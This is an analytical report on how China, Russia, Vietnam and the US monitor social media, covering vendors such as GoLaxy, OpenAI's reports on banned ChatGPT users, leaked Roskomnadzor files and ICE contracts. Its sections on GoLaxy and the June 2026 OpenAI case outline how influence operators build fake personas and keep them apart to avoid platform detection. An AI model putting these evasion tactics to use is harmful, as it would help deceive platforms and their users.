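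More chips wouldn't help the police check whether the scores were right. If a model marks a man as a likely protester and the police detain him, he doesn't protest, and the police may count the case as a success. If they only watch him and nothing happens, they can say that he was about to act or that the watching deterred him. To test the scores, officers would need to leave some high-scoring people alone and see what they did, and few officials would want to take that risk.

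An inaccurate score can still do harm. Benson and Goldstein expect such systems to target harmless people through mistaken or suspicious inferences, and to spread fear. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that surveillance doesn't need to be very accurate to work, because people who believe someone is watching will think twice about what they do. This is probably true of deterrence, but the same fear makes the authoritarian data problem worse.

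## Do Chinese services work on foreign platforms?

In China, monitoring software works alongside censors, cooperative platforms and the police, so it is hard to tell how much the software itself contributes. Some of the same firms also sell services for X, Facebook and YouTube, where Chinese officials can't order anyone to remove a post. The firms' move abroad is a rough natural experiment, because the software stays much the same without that power behind it, although the languages and readers change too.

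### Why small cities watch foreign platforms

The police in Tieling, a small city in north-eastern China, asked for thousands of accounts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, millions of internet addresses to post from, and automatic comments. Tieling, which ChinaFile ranks as a fifth-tier city, has little obvious need for a foreign audience.

Ohlberg explains such requests as an extension of domestic work. Chinese citizens and emigrants use foreign platforms, and a public opinion incident can begin there. A video that censors have deleted from Weibo may remain on X and later circulate in China again. In November 2022 Li Ying, a Chinese artist living in Italy and known as Teacher Li, became famous by posting protest videos that people in China had sent him. Local officials could not remove the videos, but their superiors could still blame them for what the videos showed.

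National bodies have broader aims. In 2019 the Beijing Customs Service Center wanted to follow foreign media in at least 60 languages, focusing on countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment abroad. In 2017 the news agency Xinhua sought a system to track foreign opinion leaders, rank them by influence and provide "guidance and control" over them. ChinaFile could not tell whether Xinhua meant to reply from its own accounts or from fake ones. The newspaper China Daily asked for an "electronic sand table", named after the models officers use to plan battles, to assess how well Chinese media were persuading foreigners.

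### GoLaxy's personas

The most detailed evidence about a service built for foreign platforms comes from the internal files of the vendor GoLaxy. In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former US defence official at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of these files, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*.

The GoLaxy files include the script of a talk, probably from 2020, for leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The script describes a system called GoPro (unrelated to the camera maker), which was meant to collect posts and news from abroad, pick out political events, and profile the people and media driving them. A writing tool would then help operators draft replies, for instance by rewording one article in several ways. Accounts posing as ordinary people would post the results on several platforms at once.

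In one version of the pitch, the developers claimed that the Ministry of State Security, a military intelligence bureau and the State Council's office for Hong Kong and Macau affairs were already using parts of the system. In another, the speaker said that more than 50 researchers were working on it without any state project or funding. They had built up "several hundred" robot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram, which the speaker called the first step of a long march. Both versions could be true if the agencies were using the tools for collecting and analysing posts, while the posting operation was still small. The speaker was also asking for more resources, and so had a reason to stress both how promising the system was and how little support it had.

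Other files look even less like descriptions of a finished system. In an undated plan, staff proposed concentrating on a Hong Kong election, raising "a batch of accounts", and posting reasonable-sounding comments under posts from anti-China accounts to divide their followers. They wanted to adapt existing technology where possible instead of building their own. A sales plan for 2020 set a target of 42 million yuan (about $6 million) and assigned more than half of it to three salespeople the company had not yet hired.

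Creating the accounts was the hardest part. GoLaxy's slides describe an "account-raising" system for 12 platforms, in which each fake persona has a nationality, language, time zone, hobbies and political leaning. New accounts would behave differently from old ones, and from accounts that a platform had just released from restrictions. Ohlberg describes how each persona posts from one device with a stable internet address, because platforms look for accounts that act together. This makes the personas harder to detect but makes each additional one more expensive, which helps explain why GoLaxy, short of money, had such trouble on Facebook. The company called foreign platforms an "uncontrolled" environment.

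GoLaxy's monitoring seems to have been more developed than its posting. A weekly report on Taiwan, dated 1 December 2023, six weeks before the island's presidential election, counted 94,791 posts and articles and about 539,000 reactions to them. About 70 per cent of the posts and articles came from news media, so the report reflected news coverage more than voters' opinions. The analysts expected a contest between the two main parties, in which the third candidate, Ko Wen-je, would probably become marginal. The main parties' candidates, Lai Ching-te and Hou Yu-ih, did come first and second, but Ko won 26 per cent of the vote. The analysts also advised mobilising an "online army" against the ruling party's messages, but the report doesn't show whether anyone did.

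GoLaxy also prepared for the 2024 US election. In a specification from March 2024, its staff planned a page that would take schedules and results from ABC News, and they expected to enter some older figures by hand. Under the headings for network analysis and map analysis, they wrote only that the requirements were undecided and that the user wanted very few steps.

Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that the files also contain profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. GoLaxy denied the findings and told the New York Times that its products rely mainly on open data and that it does not specially collect data on US officials. A profile of a politician is easy to compile from public sources, and having one is not evidence that a fake persona ever approached the politician.

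*The GoLaxy Documents*, by the Vanderbilt researchers Goldstein and Benson, describes a company that uses AI to drive "large-scale influence operations". The Record calls the company's personas "already operational" and places them in Hong Kong, Taiwan and possibly the United States. According to Defense One, the Vanderbilt researchers say the firm has launched campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. But other researchers who examined the accounts in the files found that they were at an early stage. The files are good evidence that GoLaxy collected foreign posts, wrote reports on them and ran some fake accounts, but weak evidence that the accounts changed anyone's mind.

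### What OpenAI could see

Some people who build or run these services have used ChatGPT for this work, although OpenAI does not offer it in China. OpenAI has banned several groups of these users and published its findings.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT users who wrote sales material for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant" in February 2025 or earlier. According to the material, the product read posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, looked for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. The group also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

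Another user in the group asked ChatGPT to correct code that appeared to belong to the tool. For the analysis, the code most often referred to Llama 3.1 8B, a small version of Meta's open-weight model. Such a model can run on the operator's own computer, where neither Meta nor OpenAI can monitor its use. OpenAI could read the sales claims and the code, but couldn't tell whether anyone had deployed the tool or whether the embassies had received anything.

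In October 2025, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) disclosed a similar case. A user had asked ChatGPT for help with project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six platforms, including X, TikTok and YouTube, for what the user called extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user did not run the monitoring on ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify that any Chinese agency had used the probe. OpenAI also noted that its cases appeared to involve individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it.

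The link to government was stronger in a June 2026 case. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group that probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology firm working for provincial governments. Its members posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They also used ChatGPT to edit a work report about Facebook, which recommended believable everyday personas, backup accounts, paid advertisements, and keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. These methods closely resemble GoLaxy's.

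A second group, whose requests resembled police work, asked for a monitoring system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", save their videos and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data, but none on collecting it.

Most of the posts that OpenAI traced to the two groups got little or no response. OpenAI put the second group in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. The Chinese embassy said that it was not familiar with the research and that it opposed "groundless attacks or smears", according to Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026).

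OpenAI has a commercial interest in warning about Chinese AI, and some of the fake accounts had attacked the company itself. This makes its finding that the campaigns mostly failed more credible, since a company trying to exaggerate the danger would have reported more success. But its sample is skewed towards people careless enough to put their plans into an American chatbot. One of them, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, used ChatGPT to edit reports describing a much larger effort. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), these "cyber special operations" appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the tactics, but it could not observe the local models.

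### Minority languages across the border

Ryan and colleagues found that China is also seeking to use its minority-language models, such as those from the state laboratory in Beijing, to monitor the same ethnic groups in countries along the Belt and Road. Kazakhstan, for instance, has a few hundred thousand Uyghurs, and Mongolian is the national language of Mongolia.

A tool built in China would need extra work before it could be used in these countries. Uyghurs in China write in a script based on Arabic, while those in Kazakhstan mostly use Cyrillic. Mongolian is written mainly in Cyrillic in Mongolia and in the traditional script in Inner Mongolia. Developers can convert one script to another, but the tool would still have to handle local slang and borrowed Russian words. Posts from abroad could, however, supply some of the examples of dissent that are scarce in China.

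Interest in monitoring these populations is easier to document than a working system for doing so. OpenAI reported that one person asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia and got only public information that did not include their names. Another asked it to help write a proposal for software that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs were travelling.

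Some monitoring abroad seems meant to track security risks. One form in the GoLaxy files is a request for news of coups, terrorism, tribal leaders and incidents involving Chinese-funded companies in countries including Pakistan, Iraq, Cambodia, Myanmar, Nigeria, Ethiopia and several Central Asian states. Any multinational firm might want this news to protect its workers, though the request also covers local NGOs. The form lists WhatsApp as a source, but WhatsApp encrypts private messages, so a vendor could read only the groups and channels it managed to join.

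### Is the obstacle language or control?

The methods that work best in China rely on the platforms' cooperation. District T's mass reporting, for example, worked because Chinese platforms delete content quickly when they receive many complaints at once. Chinese commenters can post from fake accounts on Weibo without much fear that it will seek them out on principle, whereas Facebook and X try to remove such accounts.

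Operators abroad have looked for other ways to get content removed. The law enforcement user described abusive reporting of dissidents' accounts. According to Taiwan News, operators also forged documents from a US county court to get posts taken down, but never fully carried out the plan. They would not have needed a forgery if they could have ordered the deletions themselves.

Fake accounts can also bury posts. Ohlberg notes that Chinese networks have tried to drown out news of protests in China, and she regards mass reporting and flooding as censorship even when the accounts are crude. Burying posts is probably the domestic method that transfers best to foreign platforms, since spam doesn't have to persuade anyone. X's head of product has alleged that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform, but nobody outside X can easily check that figure.

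The main counterargument to this emphasis on control is that language was the real obstacle, and that generative AI is removing it. China has plenty of people who can write propaganda in Chinese but far fewer who can pass for an ordinary American. Ohlberg expects language models to ease this shortage and produce material in many languages quickly. In June 2026, the operators were already asking for English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional characters that Taiwanese readers use.

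But fluent text did not get those operators an audience. In its February 2026 study, OpenAI compared posts that an influence operation had generated in the same batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably the main reason. Platforms can make it harder for an operator to build popular accounts by removing fake ones. If a platform removed a tenth of an operator's fake accounts every month, only 28 per cent of a batch would last a year (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), so the operator would keep starting again with accounts that nobody follows.

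Researchers can study only the campaigns that someone has caught, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on persuasion. According to Defense One, US intelligence officials never assessed how well foreign campaigns worked, because doing so would have meant combing through Americans' posts. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told the news site Nextgov/FCW that it remains unclear whether AI increases the campaigns' impact.

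AI is likely to help more with reading posts than with persuading people. A model that can translate and sort posts lets a small vendor cover close to the 60 languages Beijing Customs wanted, without hiring translators for each one. The vendor still has to get the data, and platforms limit automated collection. But a few public posts can be enough to identify the organiser of a demonstration in Berlin, and the Chinese police can put pressure on that person's relatives in China without controlling X.

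## How do Russia and Vietnam monitor public opinion?

Russia and Vietnam, like China, monitor public opinion at home, where the authorities have some power over what people post. Russia has two separate systems. One collects complaints about everyday problems so that local officials will answer them. The other collects criticism and signs of protest for the police, the security services and the president's staff. Vietnamese provinces look to state telecom companies and similar firms for monitoring tools, and much less is publicly known about these tools.

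### How Russian officials answer complaints

*The Kremlin is spearheading a new 'social-media monitoring system'* (2018), an article by the independent Russian news site Meduza, describes the start of the complaints system. The company Medialogia developed the software, called Incident Management, for 8.5 million roubles (about $135,000). It monitored five social networks and opened an "incident" when related complaints began to appear on several of them. Two regions were already testing it. In early 2020 President Putin ordered the creation of regional management centres, which use the software to pass complaints to the responsible offices. Every region had a centre by 1 December.

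Suppose a woman in Kemerovo, a Siberian coal city, writes in a neighbourhood group on VK, Russia's largest social network, that her street has had no lighting for a week. *Feedback platforms as a tool for regional socio-political mobilization* (Kranzeeva, Brandt and Grigorik, 2025) describes what is supposed to happen next. The software finds her post by keywords, even though she didn't address it to anyone. The centre sends it to the office in charge of lighting, which answers in the comments, where her neighbours can read the reply. A first response is due within hours. If she used the government services portal instead, she would have to log in and might wait up to 30 days, and nobody else would see the exchange. A 2022 leaflet for residents promises that the system will make sure officials fix the problem.

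Republic of Tatarstan's *Participated in a briefing on the results of digital public feedback* (2026) reports that the region of about four million people received nearly 295,000 inquiries in 2025 through Incident Management and two other channels. The total doesn't show how many problems officials solved. Outsiders can't easily find out because, as *Automating Public Feedback*, a study of governors' VK pages, reports, the centres' detailed regional statistics are closed to researchers.

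Kranzeeva and colleagues followed two disputes in the Kemerovo region. In 2023 the city began a large renovation project, and residents complained in the comments on the mayor's Telegram channel about closed streets and the terms on which they would have to move. Officials answered quickly, and nobody protested offline. The researchers say the replies kept public feeling under control, but people might not have protested about closed streets anyway. Residents could ask about decisions but not vote on them, because the city held no polls on the project.

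The second dispute was over four months of unpaid wages at the Inskaya mine in 2024. The regional government responded to the miners' appeals but couldn't say when they would be paid. Twelve miners then went on hunger strike over a debt of 145 million roubles, prompting federal investigators and the energy ministry to step in. The governor took charge, and the miners later called off a strike after new promises. Incident Management could record people's comments throughout, but the miners got action by going to the press and refusing food. Kranzeeva and colleagues conclude that officials use the system to react to complaints but ignore what the comments show about how people rate the authorities.

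### What the centres mean for governors

Russian governors had their own complaint portals before 2020 and used them to monitor mayors and local offices. The federal system puts the governors under similar scrutiny. Filatova's *The Impact of E-Participation on Decision-Making Process* reports that Russia's digital ministry now ranks regions on their use of social media and of the government's feedback platform. Zinnatullin's doctoral thesis, *Struggling for the narrative* (2024), argues that the Kremlin uses online feedback to signal to regional elites that it is monitoring their performance.

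*Centralization of the System of E-Participation in the Russian Federation* (Panfilov and Chugunov, 2024) reports interviews with 76 people in 33 regions. Of the officials, 48 per cent said that federal control over their work had increased, 28 per cent said it had not, and about 9 per cent declined to answer. The researchers suspect that some officials held back criticism of the federal government because it could harm their careers.

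Opinions of the federal projects depended heavily on people's jobs. Eighty per cent of the officials who run regional digital programmes approved. Five of the nine software developers disapproved, complaining that the projects made every region do the same thing and turned replies into a formality. Activists were split, and some called the channels a façade. A few officials objected that the new tools find more problems but come with no money to solve them, as happened at Inskaya.

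Filatova suggests that a governor might keep a regional complaint portal running alongside the federal one to "lock" bad news inside the region, much as one Chinese prefecture kept accusations from its province. Her evidence is indirect. The number of online participation channels run by regions and cities fell from 357 in early 2021 to 316 a year later, mostly because channels that duplicated the federal platform closed, then rose to 327 in 2023. Some regions may be hiding complaints, but others may just prefer their own portals.

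Russians have lost some independent alternatives to the state's complaint portals. *Electronic citizen participation in Russia* (Kabanov, Chugunov and Panfilov, 2025) describes how volunteers ran portals such as Beautiful Petersburg, which passed on complaints about the city. Most of these projects disappeared, partly because the state's portals got results faster and partly because some authorities stopped accepting complaints at their official email addresses. The researchers compare the state's complaint channels to its "nerves", a metaphor from the political scientist Karl Deutsch, but leave open how well these channels work.

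The centres also publicise their successes. In *Authoritarian responsiveness online* (2025), Zinnatullin analysed their VK pages and found mostly reports of officials handling complaints. Readers reacted most to practical posts, such as warnings of bad weather and news of financial help, and to posts promoting the centres themselves. We can't tell from those reactions whether the pages make anyone more loyal.

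### Inside Roskomnadzor's monitoring centre

In November 2022 the Belarusian hacker group Cyberpartisans announced that it had taken more than two terabytes of files from the General Radio Frequency Center (GRFC), which belongs to Roskomnadzor, the regulator that censors Russia's internet. GRFC confirmed the attack but said the hackers had not reached classified information. Meduza's *A wild boar trained by Yandex* (2023) puts GRFC's staff at around 5,000 in eight branches, while the investigative outlet IStories puts it at more than 1,000.

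The files show that GRFC's staff sent reports on protest sentiment to the Interior Ministry and prosecutors' offices. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, the centre opened an internal messaging system in December 2019, after local protests over rubbish dumps and a church planned for a park. A chat group called "Protest Moods" had 60 members in November 2022, including 15 from the Interior Ministry and nine from prosecutors' offices. GRFC sent the group daily reports based on 3,500 accounts and channels on VK, Odnoklassniki, YouTube and Telegram. An earlier leak from Roskomnadzor's office in Bashkortostan also shows monitoring of protest sentiment, which Meduza's *The hunt for 'antimilitarism'* (2022) dates to 2020.

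Many of the reports were about ordinary grievances. IStories' *How Roskomnadzor Protects Putin's Power* (2023) cites a rally against hospital cuts in the town of Shadrinsk and complaints about smog in Chelyabinsk. A regional management centre might send a smog complaint to an environmental office, but GRFC counted it as protest sentiment and reported it to the security agencies.

Staff also collected criticism of Putin, starting at 8.30 every morning, by searching for phrases such as "bald dwarf" and for the word "palace". Their reports were quite frank, and one quoted people who called Putin's meeting with residents of Kaliningrad a "cheap performance". The summaries in China's J. Prefecture were softened, and the difference is probably because GRFC was reporting on someone else's reputation rather than its own.

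GRFC found the most criticism in autumn 2022, just over 1,000 messages a week, after Putin ordered a partial mobilisation for the war in Ukraine. In a country of more than 140 million people, this figure reflects how much the staff could find and process more than how many people were angry. DFRLab's *Data leak suggests crackdown on anti-war social media posts* (2023) describes spreadsheets with about 1,700 posts and comments on mobilisation, most from Telegram and VK.

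Russia's censorship made this work harder, creating a version of the authoritarian data problem. Staff produced the reports on Putin daily in 2021 but later switched to weekly ones because the authorities had blocked so many independent media sites and social networks. An internal memo published by IStories includes a complaint that the quality of the critical material had dropped considerably.

GRFC's work affected publishers. In October 2022 its staff noticed that about 15 weather sites still showed the four regions Russia had just annexed as part of Ukraine. They compiled a list of the sites with contact details, and by 6 November ten had changed their labels. RFE/RL also found spreadsheets in which GRFC staff had collected links on subjects such as mobilisation for the search company Yandex to delete. Yandex denies receiving them and says it removes only pages that are on Roskomnadzor's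 register or that a court has banned.

### How much did people do by hand?

Most of GRFC's monitoring still depended on people. IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023) explains that software searched VK, Odnoklassniki, YouTube and a few other sites for keywords, and operators then checked each result. Staff searched Telegram, Instagram, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok by hand. One new employee reported making at least 100 "cards" a day, each recording a suspected violation, while also looking for banned anime films. When managers asked for creative ideas, a colleague replied that they were too busy to offer any.

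GRFC was also testing a neural network. An internal presentation from January 2022 gives the precision, the share of automatically found violations that a person confirmed.

| Subject | Neural network | Word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 72% | 78% |
| Suicide | 60% | 50% |
| Child sexual abuse material | 79% | 34% |
| Islamic State | 14% | 27% |
| Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist group | 20% | 30% |

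The comparison isn't quite fair, because the network apparently searched Yandex results while the word lists searched social networks. But both did badly on the two political groups. At 14 per cent precision, an operator has to check about seven results to find one real violation. The table doesn't give recall, so we can't tell how much either method missed. GRFC wanted the system to recognise insults to the president and calls to overthrow the government by 2023, but IStories found no sign in the files that it could.

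The centre had trouble hiring people to improve it. One employee suggested approaching neural network experts "on a friendly, altruistic basis". A colleague expected them to refuse rudely, since GRFC had no money for them, no interesting technology and a bad reputation among programmers.

### Oculus and Vepr

Oculus was meant to search images. GRFC wanted it to process 200,000 images a day and planned to spend 445 million roubles on it between 2022 and 2024. In August 2022, GRFC gave a first contract, worth about 57 million roubles ($800,000), to a small private company. The specification covered drugs and suicide, but also protests, men wearing make-up, and pictures comparing Putin to Hitler or a werewolf. Staff labelled training images even on holidays.

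At a demonstration in February 2022, GRFC's managers said that an early version had recognised cuts on a wrist, forbidden symbols and a person in a mask. They presented no results for detecting protests, which internal slides called the main goal. Outside experts said the developer couldn't finish such a complex system by December for that price.

DFRLab's *Russia takes next step in domestic internet surveillance* (2023) reports that a GRFC representative told the newspaper Vedomosti in February 2023 that Oculus was working. The leaked files don't mention a launch, but they can't settle whether the claim was true, because the hackers had announced the theft three months earlier. The claim would be true if GRFC had switched on a system that recognised only forbidden symbols and self-harm. Even a good version would need staff to check its false alarms.

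A second project, Vepr ("wild boar"), was meant to predict which topics would become threats. Its documents cite how quickly hidden discontent grew during perestroika, the reforms that preceded the end of the Soviet Union. GRFC planned to finish Vepr by the end of 2024 but expected delays because the specialists it needed were busy with the war. A machine-learning expert who took part in GRFC's conferences told IStories that a coin toss would probably predict better. He thought several hundred moderators would be far cheaper than automated censorship, and called the plans an excuse to steal from the budget.

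### What Vietnamese provinces buy

The Vietnamese evidence consists mostly of invitations to bid and advertisements. In *Mời tham gia các gói thầu* (2024), the information department of Ha Nam (Sở Thông tin và Truyền thông Hà Nam) invited companies to help it prepare to rent a system for monitoring the content of local websites, blogs, fan pages and social media accounts. Ha Nam was a small northern province that merged into a neighbouring one in July 2025. Officials had approved the idea, but the notice came before any contract, so it doesn't show what the province paid or received.

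Two state telecom groups offer products for monitoring public opinion. One of them, VNPT, sells vnSocial, which collects posts and comments from Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, forums and the press, estimates their influence, and scans pictures for "sensitive" or illegal content. *Lắng nghe mạng xã hội với VnSocial*, a page from the Vietnamese software award Giải thưởng Sao Khuê, recommends vnSocial to the government.

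Viettel, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, sells a similar product called Reputa. Viettel AI's *Viettel's digital technology solutions help E-Commerce businesses accelerate* claims that Reputa covers more than 70 million Facebook accounts, 8 million Facebook pages and groups, and 500,000 YouTube channels. Vietnam has about 100 million people, so 70 million accounts would cover most adults. Viettel probably can't read everything those accounts post, since many people write only for their friends. The page is aimed at online shops, and provinces may not get the same coverage.

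Viettel also pitched monitoring to Binh Phuoc, a southern province, as part of a "smart city" package. Its slides show nine centres, including one that monitors the press and media and another that takes residents' reports of local problems. QTSC, a software park in Ho Chi Minh City, says it has deployed a system for government agencies that sends real-time alerts and supports the "handling" of inappropriate content. QTSC doesn't explain what handling involves.

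### Compared with China

State ownership is common among vendors in all three countries. In Russia, the state bank VTB became Medialogia's main owner in 2019, and Interfax's *National Media Group to buy Medialogia* (2025) reports that a large media holding planned to acquire it. But GRFC bought its daily data on criticism of Putin from Brand Analytics, which also sells monitoring to ordinary businesses. Vietnam is unusual because its leading vendors also run the phone networks. They hold their customers' names and numbers, which could help the police identify the author of a post, but their monitoring products may not use this information.

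Russia separates answering complaints from suppressing criticism more clearly than China does. A Chinese cyberspace office like District T's does both, and it answers to the leaders whom a complaint embarrasses. A Russian regional centre replies in public, and Moscow can see the complaint too. This gives officials a stronger reason to respond, though the resident may get nothing more than a reply. The separation is incomplete, since GRFC reports some of the same grievances to the police. Viettel's slides also put complaints and media monitoring in separate centres, but they describe only what the company offers, and a province that bought the whole package could still run both from one office.

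In Russia in 2022, as in China, people did much of the reading. A frontline reviewer on a Chinese platform checks about a hundred times as many items a day as the GRFC employee recorded. The platform's reviewer only decides whether a post stays up, while each GRFC card opens a case that goes on to other officials. Language models could now draft such cards and check the keyword results, so GRFC may need fewer operators than it did when the hackers copied its files. The Vietnamese vendors advertise their AI models and say little about staff, but they may still rely on people. Chinese vendors also advertise software, and their clients then ask for analysts on night shifts.

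## How do democratic governments monitor social media?

Elected governments buy much the same software as Chinese offices and also pay for monitoring staff who work in shifts. Some also count their critics. They differ from Chinese offices mainly in what they can do to a platform or an author, and in who can make them stop. The best evidence comes from the United States, where inspectors review monitoring programmes and campaigners sue for internal files.

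### The pilots that nobody could grade

After the December 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, 25 senators asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to check the social media of people applying for visas. The department set up a task force and began testing tools. *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017), a review by the department's inspector general, describes three of the tests, but many names and numbers are blacked out.

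US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides who may settle in the country, ran the first two trials. In December 2015 it tried an automated search tool to see whether social media could help decide refugee applications. Staff sorted applicants by whether they had a confirmed, likely or unconfirmed account, or none. They concluded that the applicants had little presence on the platforms the tool covered. The applicants may have rarely used those platforms, or the tool may have been bad at finding their accounts.

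The second test, in April 2016, used a tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Applicants could volunteer their user names, and officers searched for accounts both with the tool and by hand. The accounts the tool returned did not always belong to the applicants, so officers had to check the results. In its *Review of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency 2.0 Social Media Pilot* (2016), dated 2 June, USCIS concluded that the tool was not a viable option and that people did the job better, citing the tool's low "match confidence". But the agency had never set a level of match confidence that would count as good enough.

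US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, began the third test in August 2016. It wanted to screen applicants for temporary visas and continue monitoring them. ICE listed some things to measure but had no plan for using the measurements to judge the test.

The inspectors objected that DHS planned to base a department-wide programme on tests that had no criteria for success. DHS accepted their recommendation to set clear standards, but noted that neither companies nor the government could screen people on a large scale when the task force began. This reasonably excuses a tool's poor performance, but not DHS's failure to decide before testing what a good tool would do.

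Internal USCIS files later described by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, show that officers flagged very few posts, although the agency admitted that its threshold for flagging was low. According to one file, officers would need training and clear guidance to tell national security concerns from anything else. The small number of flags may mean that few applicants were dangerous, or that dangerous applicants kept quiet or hid their accounts. The Heritage Foundation is on the political right, where support for vetting is stronger, but its *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting* also points out that a terrorist can simply leave an account off the list.

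### Counting criticism of ICE

ICE now monitors social media for at least two purposes: to find threats against its staff and buildings, and to find people to arrest.

For the first purpose, ICE asked bidders to monitor social media in real time and deliver a report by 11 every morning, even when there was nothing to report. Each report was to include statistics such as the number of threats against ICE's leaders, employees and buildings, and the total number of "negative references to ICE". The vendor would rate sentiment as positive, neutral or negative and provide psychological profiles. Once it identified a threat, it would look for the author's legal name, address, Social Security number, vehicle registration and relatives.

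Some of these requests are hard to reconcile with the document's rules, which limit the vendor to public pages and forbid it to interact with anyone. For example, ICE wanted to know which websites people had visited before they made a threat. Public posts don't show that, though a vendor might buy browsing data from a broker.

Like many Chinese tenders, the request was largely copied. The Intercept reported in February 2025 that it was nearly identical to a 2020 request, which had led to a $5.5 million contract with Barbaricum, a defence contractor in Washington. The list of sites to watch still included Vine, a video app that closed in 2017. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, shows that ICE extended the earlier threat-monitoring contract to 20 September 2025 and raised its potential value to about $6 million.

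Two days after that date, ICE hired Amivero, a small firm in Virginia. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that 16 companies bid, the order is worth up to $8.19 million over three years, and about 15 people work on it full time. That is up to about $180,000 a year per worker, so ICE, like the Chinese offices that want analysts on night shifts, is probably paying mostly for labour. The order's work statement lists nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky.

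The count of negative references is the strangest item. A person who calls ICE cruel has made a negative reference but not a threat. An analyst could argue that hostility sometimes surges before violence and that a running total would reveal this, but the total would also measure the agency's unpopularity each day, much like the reports on criticism of Putin that Russian censors compiled each morning. In *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*, Wilkins (2026) interprets the programme as a hunt for dissent. Wilkins summarises an investigation by the Christian Science Monitor and researchers at Berkeley, which found that ICE justified the programme by the need to identify dangers that could disrupt lawful enforcement.

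The contractors' work has had consequences for individuals. YAC News, drawing partly on an August 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that agents from ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which runs the contract, have tracked critics to their homes, a hotel and a polling station. The office exists mainly to investigate misconduct by ICE's own employees.

### Finding people to arrest

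In October 2025 ICE circulated a draft contract for the second purpose. The *Performance Work Statement* (2025) calls for at least 28 contractors at two sites, one in Vermont and one in California that would be open 24 hours a day. They would search social media, commercial databases and police records for a person's address, car, job and associates, and ICE could also have them investigate the person's family, friends and co-workers. The vendor could spend up to $1.1 million a year on new search tools. The draft still contained a drafter's question about a database of court records, and its list of platforms included Google+, which closed to the public in 2019.

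The numerical targets cover speed and output. Contractors would have 30 minutes to develop a lead in an urgent case and eight hours in a minor one, and would have to meet these deadlines in at least 75 per cent of cases. Each analyst would also have to refer at least 35 per cent of assigned cases every month. Government staff would check leads for accuracy before sending them to field offices, but the draft sets no limit on the share of wrong addresses. An analyst short of the monthly quota would therefore have a reason to pass on a doubtful match and leave the checking to government staff.

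ICE also buys software that does parts of this work:

- SocialNet, from the company ShadowDragon, maps connections between accounts. ICE (2023) described it, in a file released to the privacy group EPIC, as a data mining tool that draws graphs of links.
- Zignal Labs sells social media monitoring software that the Israeli military and the Pentagon also use, according to Schwenk (2025), in *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program*.
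- Penlink's tools combine location data with social media data, as Kiowa County Press' *How ICE's plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy* explains.
- Hootsuite is better known for helping companies schedule their posts. Its new ICE contract covers AI monitoring, visual recognition and analysis of historical data, according to Kimery (2026), in *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions*.

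These descriptions come from contracts and sales language, so they show what the tools are supposed to do. Palantir's app Elite does indicate uncertainty by giving each address a "confidence score" based on how recent and reliable the underlying data seem, according to Ford School (2026), a University of Michigan guide. The guide also reports that ICE pays private investigators to check the results, and that it uses software from Paragon to break into phones and read encrypted chats. Spying on private messages is different from monitoring public opinion, but an agency that can do both can move from a public post to its author's private conversations.

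### What the courts have decided

The State Department also has a reason to read social media posts, because it can revoke the visas of people who wrote them. Three unions, including the United Auto Workers, sued it and DHS on 16 October 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the unions claim that the two departments search for online opinions the government dislikes and threaten the immigration status of the people who hold them, to keep others silent. The Intercept (2025) reported that the unions call the programme "catch and revoke" and describe it as powered by AI. Earlier suits had challenged individual visa decisions, but Lisa Femia, a lawyer for the unions, said this was the first to challenge the surveillance behind them.

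Suits against surveillance often fail at the start because plaintiffs must show that it harmed them, and they usually can't prove they were watched. According to Law360, the government asked the judge in March 2026 to dismiss the unions' case, and the unions answered that the damage to their members' speech was enough harm to sue over. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York let the case go ahead, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. He has not ruled that the programme is unlawful, and the unions still have to prove that it works as they say.

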